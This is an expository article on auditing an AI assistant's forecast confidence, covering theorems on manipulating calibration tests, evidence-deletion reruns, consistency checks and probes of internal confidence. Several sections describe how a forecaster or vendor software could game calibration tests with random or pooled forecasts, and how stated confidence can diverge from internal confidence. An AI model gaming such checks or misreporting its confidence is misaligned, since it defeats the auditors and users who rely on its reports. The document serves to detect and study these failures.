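A one-round test that must accept true forecasts at least 95% of the time has to accept a forecast of 50% whatever happens. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass by saying 50%.

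Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, covers tests applied to an infinite series of forecasts and outcomes. The test must be a Borel function, a technical condition that practically any rule one could write down meets. Shmaya proves that a strategy exists for beating each such test but doesn't provide one.

| Result | "Pass" | "Manipulate" |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | The calibration score approaches zero | Use random forecasts that achieve this almost surely, whatever the outcomes |
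| Sandroni | A test accepts the forecasts after a fixed number of rounds | Use random forecasts that pass on every outcome sequence with at least the probability guaranteed to true forecasts |
| Shmaya | A test accepts the infinite series of forecasts and outcomes | Choose a forecasting rule at random that passes on every outcome sequence with a probability as close as desired to that guarantee |

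### Testing the whole forecasting method

All three results concern tests that use only the forecasts made and the outcomes. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) avoids these results by requiring the expert to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give the probability the expert would state after every possible history.

The test starts from a fixed list of reference sequences of outcomes. It marks every sequence that is not on the list but begins the same way as one that is. The shared beginnings are long enough that the expert's own theory gives the marked sequences a tiny total probability. The test repeats this with ever smaller probabilities and rejects the theory if the actual sequence of outcomes is marked every time. A true theory passes with probability 1. For anyone who picks a theory at random, there is a topologically large set of outcome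 sequences on which they are certain to fail.

Being "large" in that sense implies nothing about probability. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend using the test. They also describe a version that can reject a theory after finitely many rounds, but Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that rejection may take an extremely long time.

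Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an expert can still forecast in a way that passes with high probability when the auditor keeps the test secret by picking it at random. The result applies to tests that use only the forecasts made and the outcomes, and it assumes the expert knows each test's probability of being picked.

### Assuming more about the events

The impossibility results assume that a test must accept true forecasts under every conceivable process, but an auditor can use a test that does so only for a narrower set of processes. For example, if every delivery had the same unknown chance of being late, a test could require the same forecast each time and compare it with the long-run frequency. An uninformed forecaster would have no reliable way to pass.

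Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider a broader class, in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. They construct a test that nobody can manipulate if it uses infinite data, but manipulation remains possible with any finite amount. The test may also reject an honest forecaster if deliveries don't belong to the assumed class.

Another approach relies on limits to the forecaster's computing power. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra that treats the outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors. To manipulate the test, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers efficiently. The test runs quickly, but the outcomes of real deliveries don't encode numbers and their factors.

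### Comparing several forecasters

Comparison with a second forecaster can show that the 70% reports in the first example are misreports. Suppose a rival honestly reports 90% and 50% instead. When the first forecaster says 70% and the rival says 90%, about 90% of the cases come true, so the first forecaster fails and the rival passes. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test applies this idea by checking how often events occur for each combination of forecasts.

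*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) ranks two forecasters by the likelihood ratio for all the observed outcomes. In this example, it would take about 30 cases to reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in the honest rival's favor, by the same calculation used earlier for the betting test.

Ranking two forecasters doesn't establish that the winner is right. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the ranking will favor someone who always says 60% over someone who always says 10%. As with reconciling two models, the comparison can't reveal an error that both forecasters share, so it doesn't help to add a rival that pools the same cases. Foster and Vohra's survey also cites a result that several uninformed forecasters can each manipulate a comparative test without coordinating.

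### Contracts that uninformed forecasters refuse

If expertise consists only of what the expert already knows, a company cannot screen out charlatans by offering terms that only an informed forecaster would accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) prove in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* that any contract every expert would accept is also acceptable to a charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes.

The result changes if experts can gather information after signing. Under the contract, the forecaster receives a fixed fee, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each giving a different outcome a 75% chance. A study costing $5 identifies the right theory 75% of the time. Someone who considers the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and the study reduces that to 37.5%.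 With a fee of $45 and a penalty of $100, an expert expects to gain $2.50 after paying for the study. A charlatan with the same beliefs can't use the study and expects to lose $5.

A charlatan who strongly favours one theory would still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that attracts all experts can also deter charlatans of every belief. The company must also know roughly how much the expert can learn and at what cost.

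*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract that works with a single outcome. It pays a small bonus plus the amount by which the expert's Brier score beats a rival's. An informed expert can expect at least the bonus. An uninformed expert refuses if it judges the contract by the worst case, in which the rival knows the truth. The refusal is the useful evidence, because one outcome would reveal little about either forecast. The contract fails when uninformed experts give identical forecasts, as two copies of the same AI model might, because they then collect the bonus.

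### Which assumptions fit an AI model

The coin-tossing strategy needs a running record of forecasts and outcomes. A fixed model that handles each delivery with no memory of the others can't use this strategy. Software that adjusts the model's forecast before the user sees it could use the strategy if the vendor gives it past results. An auditor can look for such software by comparing the model's output with the forecast shown to the user.

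A forecaster doesn't need memory to pool cases. An instruction to avoid extreme figures, or a final step that turns both 90% and 50% into 70%, would be enough to cause pooling. For the supplier forecast, pooling is the more realistic concern.

The theorems of Sandroni and Shmaya apply to an auditor who has only past forecasts and outcomes, as is often the case for customers of a closed model. An auditor with a saved copy of the model can also check what it would have stated on different evidence. Olszewski and Sandroni's test depends on such information, although nobody could collect a forecast for every possible history. The vendor would have to commit to the weights and software before the outcomes arrive, because after an update the forecasts would no longer all come from the same model.

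Randomness is also easier to detect in a saved model. If the assistant chose between 60% and 70% by chance, rerunning it on the same reports with other seeds would produce both numbers. The strategy still works at the time even if the seed is saved, because delivery times don't normally depend on the assistant's random numbers.

The theorems also assume a forecaster that knows the test and tries to pass it. They prove that manipulation is possible, but experiments, discussed below, are needed to find out whether AI agents do it when they are rewarded for being trusted.

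The assumption that the auditor knows nothing about the process fits the supplier case worst. The auditor already knows the supplier's record, how reliable such reports are, and which of them were copies. None of this information comes from the assistant's track record, so the assistant can't manipulate it through its choice of forecasts.

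## Testing the number against the evidence the model had

An auditor can check the 87% against what the assistant read by deciding which evidence counts and working out what probability it supports. If the original model is still available, the auditor can also alter the evidence, run the model again and see whether its stated confidence changes by the right amount.

### Which evidence counts

Ye and colleagues count as evidence the question, the date, everything the agent's searches returned and any notes it carried over from earlier forecasts. They leave out the reasoning and calculations the agent produced while forecasting. In the supplier case, the evidence is therefore the three reports, the company's statement that the supplier misses half its deadlines, and anything about the supplier in the assistant's saved notes.

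A large information gap means the search was poor, and a large reporting gap means the number didn't reflect what the search had found. Ye and colleagues prove that under a proper scoring rule, the two gaps add up to the forecaster's expected loss beyond that of the best possible forecast. For the Brier score, each gap is a squared difference. Suppose the assistant's material doesn't settle whether the reports are copies, and a further search would show that they are copies in half of such cases and independent in the other half. Without that search, the best forecast is the average of 65% and 86.5%, or about 76%.

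| | Reports are copies | Reports are independent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast after a full search | 65% | 86.5% | 76% |
| Information gap | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Reporting gap if the assistant states 87% | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Total loss from stating 87% | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

The gaps add up to the total only in the last column (apart from rounding). They may not add up in an individual case, so the auditor has to work out the reporting gap from the documents rather than by subtracting one error from another.

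Ye and colleagues also measured the gaps separately. They saved the articles found by two agents, one trained to forecast and one untrained, and had four models without search tools forecast from each set. Every model did better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. When the two agents' own models read the same articles, the trained model did better by about 0.06. It also did better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of its advantage didn't come from reading the evidence.

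An auditor could also give the three supplier reports to other models. If they all answered about 65%, the fault would seem to lie in the assistant's reporting. But if they answered 87%, they might share the assistant's mistake, so calculating the probability that the reports support is safer where possible.

### Altering the record

The test has these steps:

1. Restore the saved prompt, documents and settings, and run the unaltered record several times to see how much the number varies by itself.
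2. For each planned change, write down how far it should move the supported probability.
3. Delete one report, then all three.
4. Reverse the reports, so that they predict an on-time delivery.
5. Merge the copies into one document.
6. Change the order of the reports.
7. In a separate run, ask for the probability that the delivery will be on time.
8. Run each version several times and compare the average shift with the one written down.

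The table gives the expected results if the documents reveal the copying. The last column shows the results for an assistant that treats the copies as independent reports.

| Version of the record | Supported probability | Copies counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 86.5% |
| Second report deleted | 65% | 77.5% |
| All three deleted | 50% | 50% |
| All three reversed | 35% | 13.5% |
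| Copies merged into one | 65% | 65% |
| Order changed | 65% | 86.5% |
| Probability of an on-time delivery | 35% | 13.5% |

Merging the copies should change nothing, but it lowers the second assistant's number by more than 21 points, which is the clearest sign of double counting. Changing the order can't reveal this error.

Deleting one report at a time can mislead the auditor when the three reports are copies. An assistant that handles copies correctly stays at 65% whichever report is missing, just as it would if it had ignored all three. The auditor should delete all three together to see whether the assistant used them, and should also reverse them together. If only one is reversed, it contradicts the others and is no longer a copy, so it becomes unclear what the evidence supports.

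### Allowing for random variation

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time, renumbered the rest and averaged the stated probability over three runs. They also reran the original prompts as a control. Of 1,303 deletions, 460 moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the article's influence.

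Three runs per version is a small sample. If a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even if the deleted article had no effect. A 5-point shift may also be appropriate, since the test can show that an article affected the answer but not whether the effect was too large.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

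16(s/d)²

runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 5 points, about five runs are enough to detect the 9-point drop expected when the double-counting assistant loses one copy. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 100. An auditor who deletes 20 documents in turn should also expect about one false alarm at that significance level.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried adding evidence, inserting one misleading article written by another AI model into each of 489 prompts. On 81% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a model accounts for the quality of its sources.

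### How large the shift should be

Percentage points are a poor measure of how strongly a model reacted to a report. A report that is right 65% of the time should raise a probability from 50% to 65%, but should raise a probability of 90% only to about 94%. Both changes multiply the odds by 1.86. The logarithm of that factor is the weight of the evidence, often measured in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm). One supplier report is worth 2.7 decibans. Moving from 50% to 87% takes 8.3 decibans, about three times what one report and two copies of it justify, since the copies add no evidence.

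Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this measure to test models on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a particular cancer cell line. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers then compared the size of the updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

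A slope summarises the comparison. It is 1 if updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. A version of Qwen3 trained on the task came closest to 1, at 0.89. Another trained version had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so a good forecasting record doesn't guarantee that a model gives each piece of evidence the right weight.

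These slopes are averages over many hypotheses, so they give an auditor a reason to suspect overreaction but can't establish it in one forecast.

Igoe and colleagues also paired a result that supported the hypothesis with an opposite one, made by flipping the direction of the effect. Seeing both results should shift a model's confidence, measured in decibans, by the sum of the shifts each result causes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans on average, which changes the odds by about 6%. Claude Opus 5 missed by 1.55 decibans, or about 43%, and Qwen3 without reasoning missed by 7.54, a factor of nearly six.

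### Double counting when the right answer is known

In the biology experiments, nobody could calculate the correct probability from the evidence. Shao and colleagues made that possible by inventing 2,976 small worlds with known rules. Each world has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and a 25%, 50% or 75% starting chance that the state is 1. Each of two sources has a reading of the state and issues three reports of that reading. If a source's reading is wrong, its three reports tend to be wrong together. Each report may also misstate the reading independently of the others.

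The study varies the dependence between reports from the same source while keeping each report's accuracy at 65%. Dependence is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. At 0 the reports err independently, and at 1 they are always right or wrong together, as copies are. The study used 744 worlds at each of four levels of dependence.

The prompt gives the model all the rules and error rates, so the exact answer follows from probability theory. Let a be the chance that a source's reading is right and e the chance that a report misstates it. If all three reports from one source say 1, their likelihood ratio is

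[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

The top line is the probability of three such reports if the state is 1, which can happen if the source is right and every report repeats its reading, or if the source is wrong and every report misstates it. The bottom line is the same calculation for a state of 0. At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the ratio is about 2.87. Starting from even odds, that gives a 74% probability that the state is 1.

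Applied to three supplier reports from one source, the four levels give these results:

| Dependence | Chance the source is right | Chance a report misstates it | Equivalent number of independent reports | Supported probability of a late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

The copied reports belong in the last row. If three journalists had instead each written up the same phone call and made their own mistakes, one of the middle rows might fit better. An auditor who knows only that the dependence is at least 0.3 can give a range of 65% to 74%, so 87% is still at least 13 points too high.

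Shao and colleagues scored four models by the squared distance between their answers and the exact probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted agreeing reports at every level, not only when they were pure copies. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed too close to the starting probability. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one report with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another. Opus and Sol gave almost the same answer for both, so they didn't treat the paraphrase as new evidence.

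These results depend partly on how much the prompt disclosed. In a follow-up with 998 of the worlds, the prompt described the dependence only in words and left out the error rates. Opus then matched the exact probability in 319 worlds and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. The models no longer had the figures they needed, so many of the misses weren't errors of reasoning. But real reports don't come with error rates either, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how these models would handle the supplier case.

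### Why "count each source once" can make answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how often the models' answers matched that rule when the reports were independent, and how the instruction changed their average squared error.

| Model | Answers matching the rule, dependence 0 | Change in error, dependence 0 | Change in error, dependence 1 |
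|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.014 | −0.003 |

At a dependence of 0, the three reports share a source but err independently, so each should count in full. The instruction instead makes the model discard four of the six reports. Opus and Sol were almost exactly right before the instruction, and following it perfectly made them less accurate. In the supplier case, it would lower a correct 86.5% to 65%. When the reports are pure copies, the instruction is correct, and it helped Haiku, which had been overcounting copies.

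Luna's answers improved even though it rarely followed the rule. They had been so far off that even a partial response to the instruction brought them closer to the exact probability. An auditor can't judge such an instruction by whether the model follows it, and shouldn't treat the resulting answer as the probability the evidence supports unless the reports really are copies.

### The order and wording of the evidence

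Rearranging the reports shouldn't change the forecast unless their order carries information. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong result at four different positions among nine neutral ones. Qwen3 without reasoning gave the strong result 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first than when it came later, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 54%. Claude Opus 5 gave it slightly more weight in later positions, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect of position. Comparing only the first and last positions could miss an order effect, because one trained model gave extra weight to both.

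Order can also matter when a model receives evidence in stages. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict others without writing out their reasoning. Changing the order of the points could change the final predictions. A standard statistical comparison model always ended in the same state regardless of order. If the assistant read the three supplier reports one after another, an auditor should test it with the reports in all six orders.

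Even a small change of wording can move the number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same new information to models either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. In all 15 combinations of model and settings tested, learned information moved the probability in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, the "someone said" version moved it less, by 2 to 9 points.

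It may be reasonable to give hearsay less weight. Jhang's data specify only which way each statement should move the probability, not how far. An auditor editing a record should keep the original framing. If "a report predicts that the supplier will be late" becomes "the supplier will be late" in the merged document, the new wording could raise the number and hide the effect of merging the copies.

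How the auditor asks for the probability also affects the answer. Jhang compared asking for one estimate with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. In all 15 combinations, the five-estimate format produced fewer answers of 0% or 100%, but in many of them it also made the models respond less to new information. The auditor should therefore ask for a single number if the assistant originally gave one.

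### Consistency between related forecasts

An auditor can also check whether the assistant's answers to related questions are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten conditions that consistent answers must meet. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose the assistant gives 87% for a late delivery and, in a separate run, 25% for an on-time one. If it paid 87 cents for a bet that returns $1 when the delivery is late, and 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 when it is on time, it would spend $1.12 and get back only $1 either way.

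Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Because answers vary from run to run, they tolerate a small profit, roughly what forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite would give. By their formula, 87% and 25% fail the test, but 87% and 20% narrowly pass.

The auditor should ask the two questions in separate runs. If the assistant sees both at once, it can subtract the first answer from 100 to get the second. In Lei and Cooper's experiments, asking for several predictions together similarly made the predictions more consistent with each other but less faithful to the observed points.

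Another condition on the list suits the supplier case better. The probability of a late delivery must equal the average of its probability if the reports are copies and its probability if they aren't, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose the assistant, in separate runs, gives a 40% chance that the reports are copies, 65% for a late delivery if they are, and 86.5% if they aren't. Its forecast should then be

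0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 86.5% ≈ 78%

Stating 87% would be inconsistent with the model's own doubts about the reports. However, the order in which a model is asked for probabilities can affect its answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two models for the prior, the posterior and the likelihoods of the evidence, and their estimates changed substantially when the likelihoods were asked for first instead of last.

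Consistency is related to accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on models from 2024, violations of some conditions correlated above 0.9 with worse Brier scores, though violations of others were poor predictors. But a consistent forecast can still be wrong. An assistant that counts copies as independent evidence could give probabilities of 86.5% and 13.5%, which sum to 100% even though both are wrong.

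A developer can also improve consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy certain consistency conditions. It did better on those conditions but not on others, and its forecasts weren't more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) trains a model to revise another forecaster's answers, with consistency across related questions as an explicit goal. If a vendor adjusts forecasts for consistency, the auditor should also test the original forecasts, since the adjustment could hide contradictions in them.

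### Evidence from training data

The calculation so far assumes that the record was the assistant's only evidence. The assistant may also have learned something about the supplier in training, such as a history of strikes at its factory. That is evidence too, but an auditor can't remove it by editing the prompt.

The auditor can run the record without the reports to get a rough idea of how much anything else affects the number. If the assistant then says 70% instead of the 50% base rate, something other than the documents is raising the number. One real report would take it from 70% to 81%, so if the assistant had good grounds for the 70%, the auditor's figure of 65% would be too low. With one report and two copies, 87% would be justified only if the assistant's training supported a probability of about 78% before it read anything. The auditor can look for public information from before the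 model's training ended that would justify that starting probability.

The extra 20 points might also come from a habit of predicting delays, which isn't evidence. To check, the auditor can replace the supplier's name with an invented one throughout the record. If the number the model gives without the reports stays at 70%, knowledge of this supplier probably isn't the cause. If it falls to 50%, the name mattered, though the model may have picked up an undeserved reputation.

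*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes the evidence for a claim in stages and records whether the model changes its verdict to "not enough information". A model that still gives a firm verdict when no evidence remains is probably relying on what it learned in training. If the verdict stays the same after the first removal but changes after a later one, the model may instead have cited the wrong evidence.

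Measuring shifts in decibans partly avoids the problem, because a new report should multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the starting point. This works only if the report is new to the model. If the model had already learned the first report's contents in training, reading it again would add no evidence, and the model could count even a single report twice.

### What reruns can't establish

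Reruns show how the model tends to respond to the evidence, which may differ from how it responded on the day of the forecast. Suppose the auditor runs the unaltered record 20 times, and the assistant gives about 65% in 19 runs and 87% in one. It normally handles the copies well, and the original 87% was probably due to chance, but the company still received a number that the evidence didn't support.

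If all 20 runs give about 87%, and merging the copies lowers the number to 65%, double counting is the most likely explanation for the original forecast, though the assistant could have reached 87% another way that day. Exact replay can reproduce the original run, but it can't show what that run would have produced with different evidence. Once the auditor changes a report, the model may also write different reasoning before it reaches the number.

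The auditor can calculate the reporting gap without resolving this, even if the model no longer exists. If the saved documents show the copying and the model had no relevant knowledge from training, the evidence supported 65% and the assistant reported 87%.

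## Comparing the stated number with the model's internal confidence

An assistant that states 87% confidence when the evidence supports 65% may have overcounted the copies, or it may have stated more confidence than it had internally. An auditor can compare the stated number with estimates of internal confidence from token probabilities, repeated answers and activations to tell these errors apart. These methods require different kinds of access to the model, fail in different ways and often disagree.

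### Token probabilities

For a short answer such as "late", the steps are:

1. Feed the saved prompt and answer to the original model, or take the token probabilities from the log.
2. Read the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer.
3. Combine them with a geometric mean, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long.
4. If only a few answers are allowed, divide by the total probability of all the allowed answers.

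The auditor needs log-probabilities, which can come from the company's log, an open model or a provider that returns them. Obtaining them takes little extra work because the model computes them anyway.

The last step can change the result substantially. Suppose the model gives "late" a probability of 0.3 and "on time" 0.1, and spreads the other 0.6 over openings such as "The delivery". The confidence in "late" is 30% without the last step and 75% with it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared confidence with and without this step on small open models. In the most extreme case, a model classifying film reviews had a calibration error of 0.891 without the step and 0.066 with it.

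The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models and measured each answer's token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. An auditor should therefore measure token probability using the saved prompt, word for word.

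A token probability measures how predictable the next word is. If the assistant has just written "all three reports point to a delay, so the delivery will be", "late" is almost certain to follow, even if the earlier reasoning raised doubts.

One alternative is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of common variants of each word, such as capitalised forms, so that the result depends less on formatting.

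Another is to look at the other numbers the model might have stated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence and averages them:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Adding 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range, so an 8 counts as 85%. If the assistant gave the digit 8 a probability of 0.4, and 7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 each, the average would be 76%, and the stated 87% would have been toward the high end of the answers it was likely to give. But a habit of writing high numbers would inflate this average as well as the stated confidence.

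### Agreement among repeated answers

The second method requires only query access to the same model, so it also works for closed models. The auditor repeats the original question several times with random sampling, and a person or another model compares each new answer with the original. Liu and Cohan define confidence in a sentence as 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it.

Twenty reruns use about twenty times as much compute as the original forecast. Checking a long chain of reasoning step by step can use much more. One procedure, described below, generates up to 40,000 extra tokens by sampling 10 continuations of up to 200 tokens at each of up to 20 steps.

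The typical error is that the model repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from three OpenAI models by asking each question 50 times. On difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those consistent results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

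More samples wouldn't have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested it. A second model may not help either, because two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

When a model makes the same forecast repeatedly, agreement between its answers measures how stable the prediction is, not how probable the outcome is. A forecaster who thinks a delay is 65% likely should predict "late" every time, because a delay is more likely than not. Twenty identical predictions are compatible with an internal confidence of 65%.

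### Probes

A probe is a simple predictor that reads a quantity from the model's activations. To build one, an auditor would:

1. collect many questions with known answers, have the model answer each one repeatedly and record how often it is right;
2. save the activations at one layer and one position, such as the end of the prompt;
3. fit a weighted sum of those activations that predicts how often the model is right;
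4. check the fit on separate questions, then apply the probe to the disputed case.

This comparison requires access to the model's activations. Most of the work is in collecting the questions and training the probe, and each further case takes almost no extra work. For the supplier forecast, the training questions should be delivery forecasts with known outcomes, because a probe trained on trivia might not work on deliveries.

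A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the repeated wording of the supplier reports leaves a trace in the activations, but the assistant still counts them as three separate reports. A probe trained on past outcomes could learn that this trace is associated with fewer delays and output 65%. The auditor might then conclude that the assistant was internally 65% confident and overstated its confidence, when the probe had only made a better forecast from the same activations.

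### The formula applied to one forecast

Suppose the auditor applies all three methods to the supplier forecast and calculates the faithfulness score (1 minus the absolute gap) for each:

| Method | Internal confidence in a delay | Faithfulness of the stated 87% | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "late" | 71% | 0.84 | Overstated by 16 points |
| Repeated answers (19 of 20 predict "late") | 95% | 0.92 | Understated by 8 points |
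| Probe | 62% | 0.75 | Overstated by 25 points |

The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so the auditor should record the direction separately. Here, the highest score comes from the only method by which the assistant appears too cautious. That method is also the least suited to a forecast, since a model that thought a delay 65% likely could have given the same 19 answers.

### Disagreement on identical reasoning

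In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues at Yale University applied the formula to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The study covers seven models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and five datasets, but only two of the models were run on all five. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The team compared that score with three estimates of internal confidence:

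- The token measure is high when the model's top five candidates for the next token include one clear favorite and four very unlikely alternatives.
- The hidden-state measure combines token probabilities with the similarity between activations in successive steps. It isn't a trained probe.
- The repeated-answer measure restarts the reasoning at a given step and counts how many of 10 continuations are consistent with the original.

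To score a dataset, the researchers average the gaps within each chain of reasoning, sort the chains by internal confidence and divide them into equal groups. They then weight each group by the range of confidence it covers. Without this weighting, a model that is usually confident could get a high score by always sounding decisive.

The table gives the results for QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.

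| Dataset | Answers right | Score, token measure | Score, hidden states | Score, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 87% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 82% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 65% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 47% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 11% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

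The smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged 0.78, 0.77 and 0.66 on the same measures. Both models' faithfulness was similar across datasets, even though their accuracy varied widely.

Scores in this range are weaker than they look. A model that always sounded 75% sure, while its internal confidence ranged evenly from 50% to 100%, would score 0.875 even though its wording carried no information about that confidence. Correlations are more informative here. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with the repeated-answer measure.

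The measures also gave different results for individual chains. In one LegalBench case, QwQ-32B correctly answered that a sentence did not overrule an earlier legal ruling. The model's wording had an average decisiveness of 0.565.

| Measure | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Token measure | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Hidden states | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Repeated answers | 0.880 | 0.615 |

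(The faithfulness scores are lower than the averages alone would imply, because gaps in opposite directions at different steps don't cancel.)

Some of this disagreement comes from the scales. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would have lowered the 0.676 to about 0.54, slightly below the decisiveness of the wording. The difference between such a measure and a stated probability isn't meaningful unless the measure is first converted into a probability.

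A simple mistake can be easier to reproduce than a complicated correct argument. In one case, two models read a story about a logbook and had to say where a character would look for it. QwQ-32B gave the wrong answer after three steps, with a repeated-answer confidence of 1, while DeepSeek-R1-8B gave the right one after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

Models that sounded more cautious did not reflect their internal confidence more faithfully. Training Llama 3.1 8B on long chains of reasoning lowered its decisiveness on SuperGPQA from 0.80 to 0.46, but its hidden-state confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompting reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully barely changed the average scores.

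When the stated confidence is a phrase instead of a number, its value in the formula is also uncertain. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 such phrases and found that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. Liu and Cohan found that a model's ranking of phrases by internal confidence was fairly stable between tasks, but mainly because unhedged sentences differed clearly from the rest. Without those sentences, the correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

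### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked for the two quantities inside the model. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any training as a chatbot.

The first probe was trained to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. It used activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the number the model would state.

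Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from 1 if they are the same to 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Sets of ten directions for the two quantities were also about as far apart as random sets.

Miao and Ungar then compared two ways of asking the model for its confidence. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They suggest that the model may treat the effort of a hard problem as a sign of confidence. The assistant in the supplier case also gave its forecast and its confidence together. An auditor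 could ask for the confidence separately, but that would produce a different number from the one the company received.

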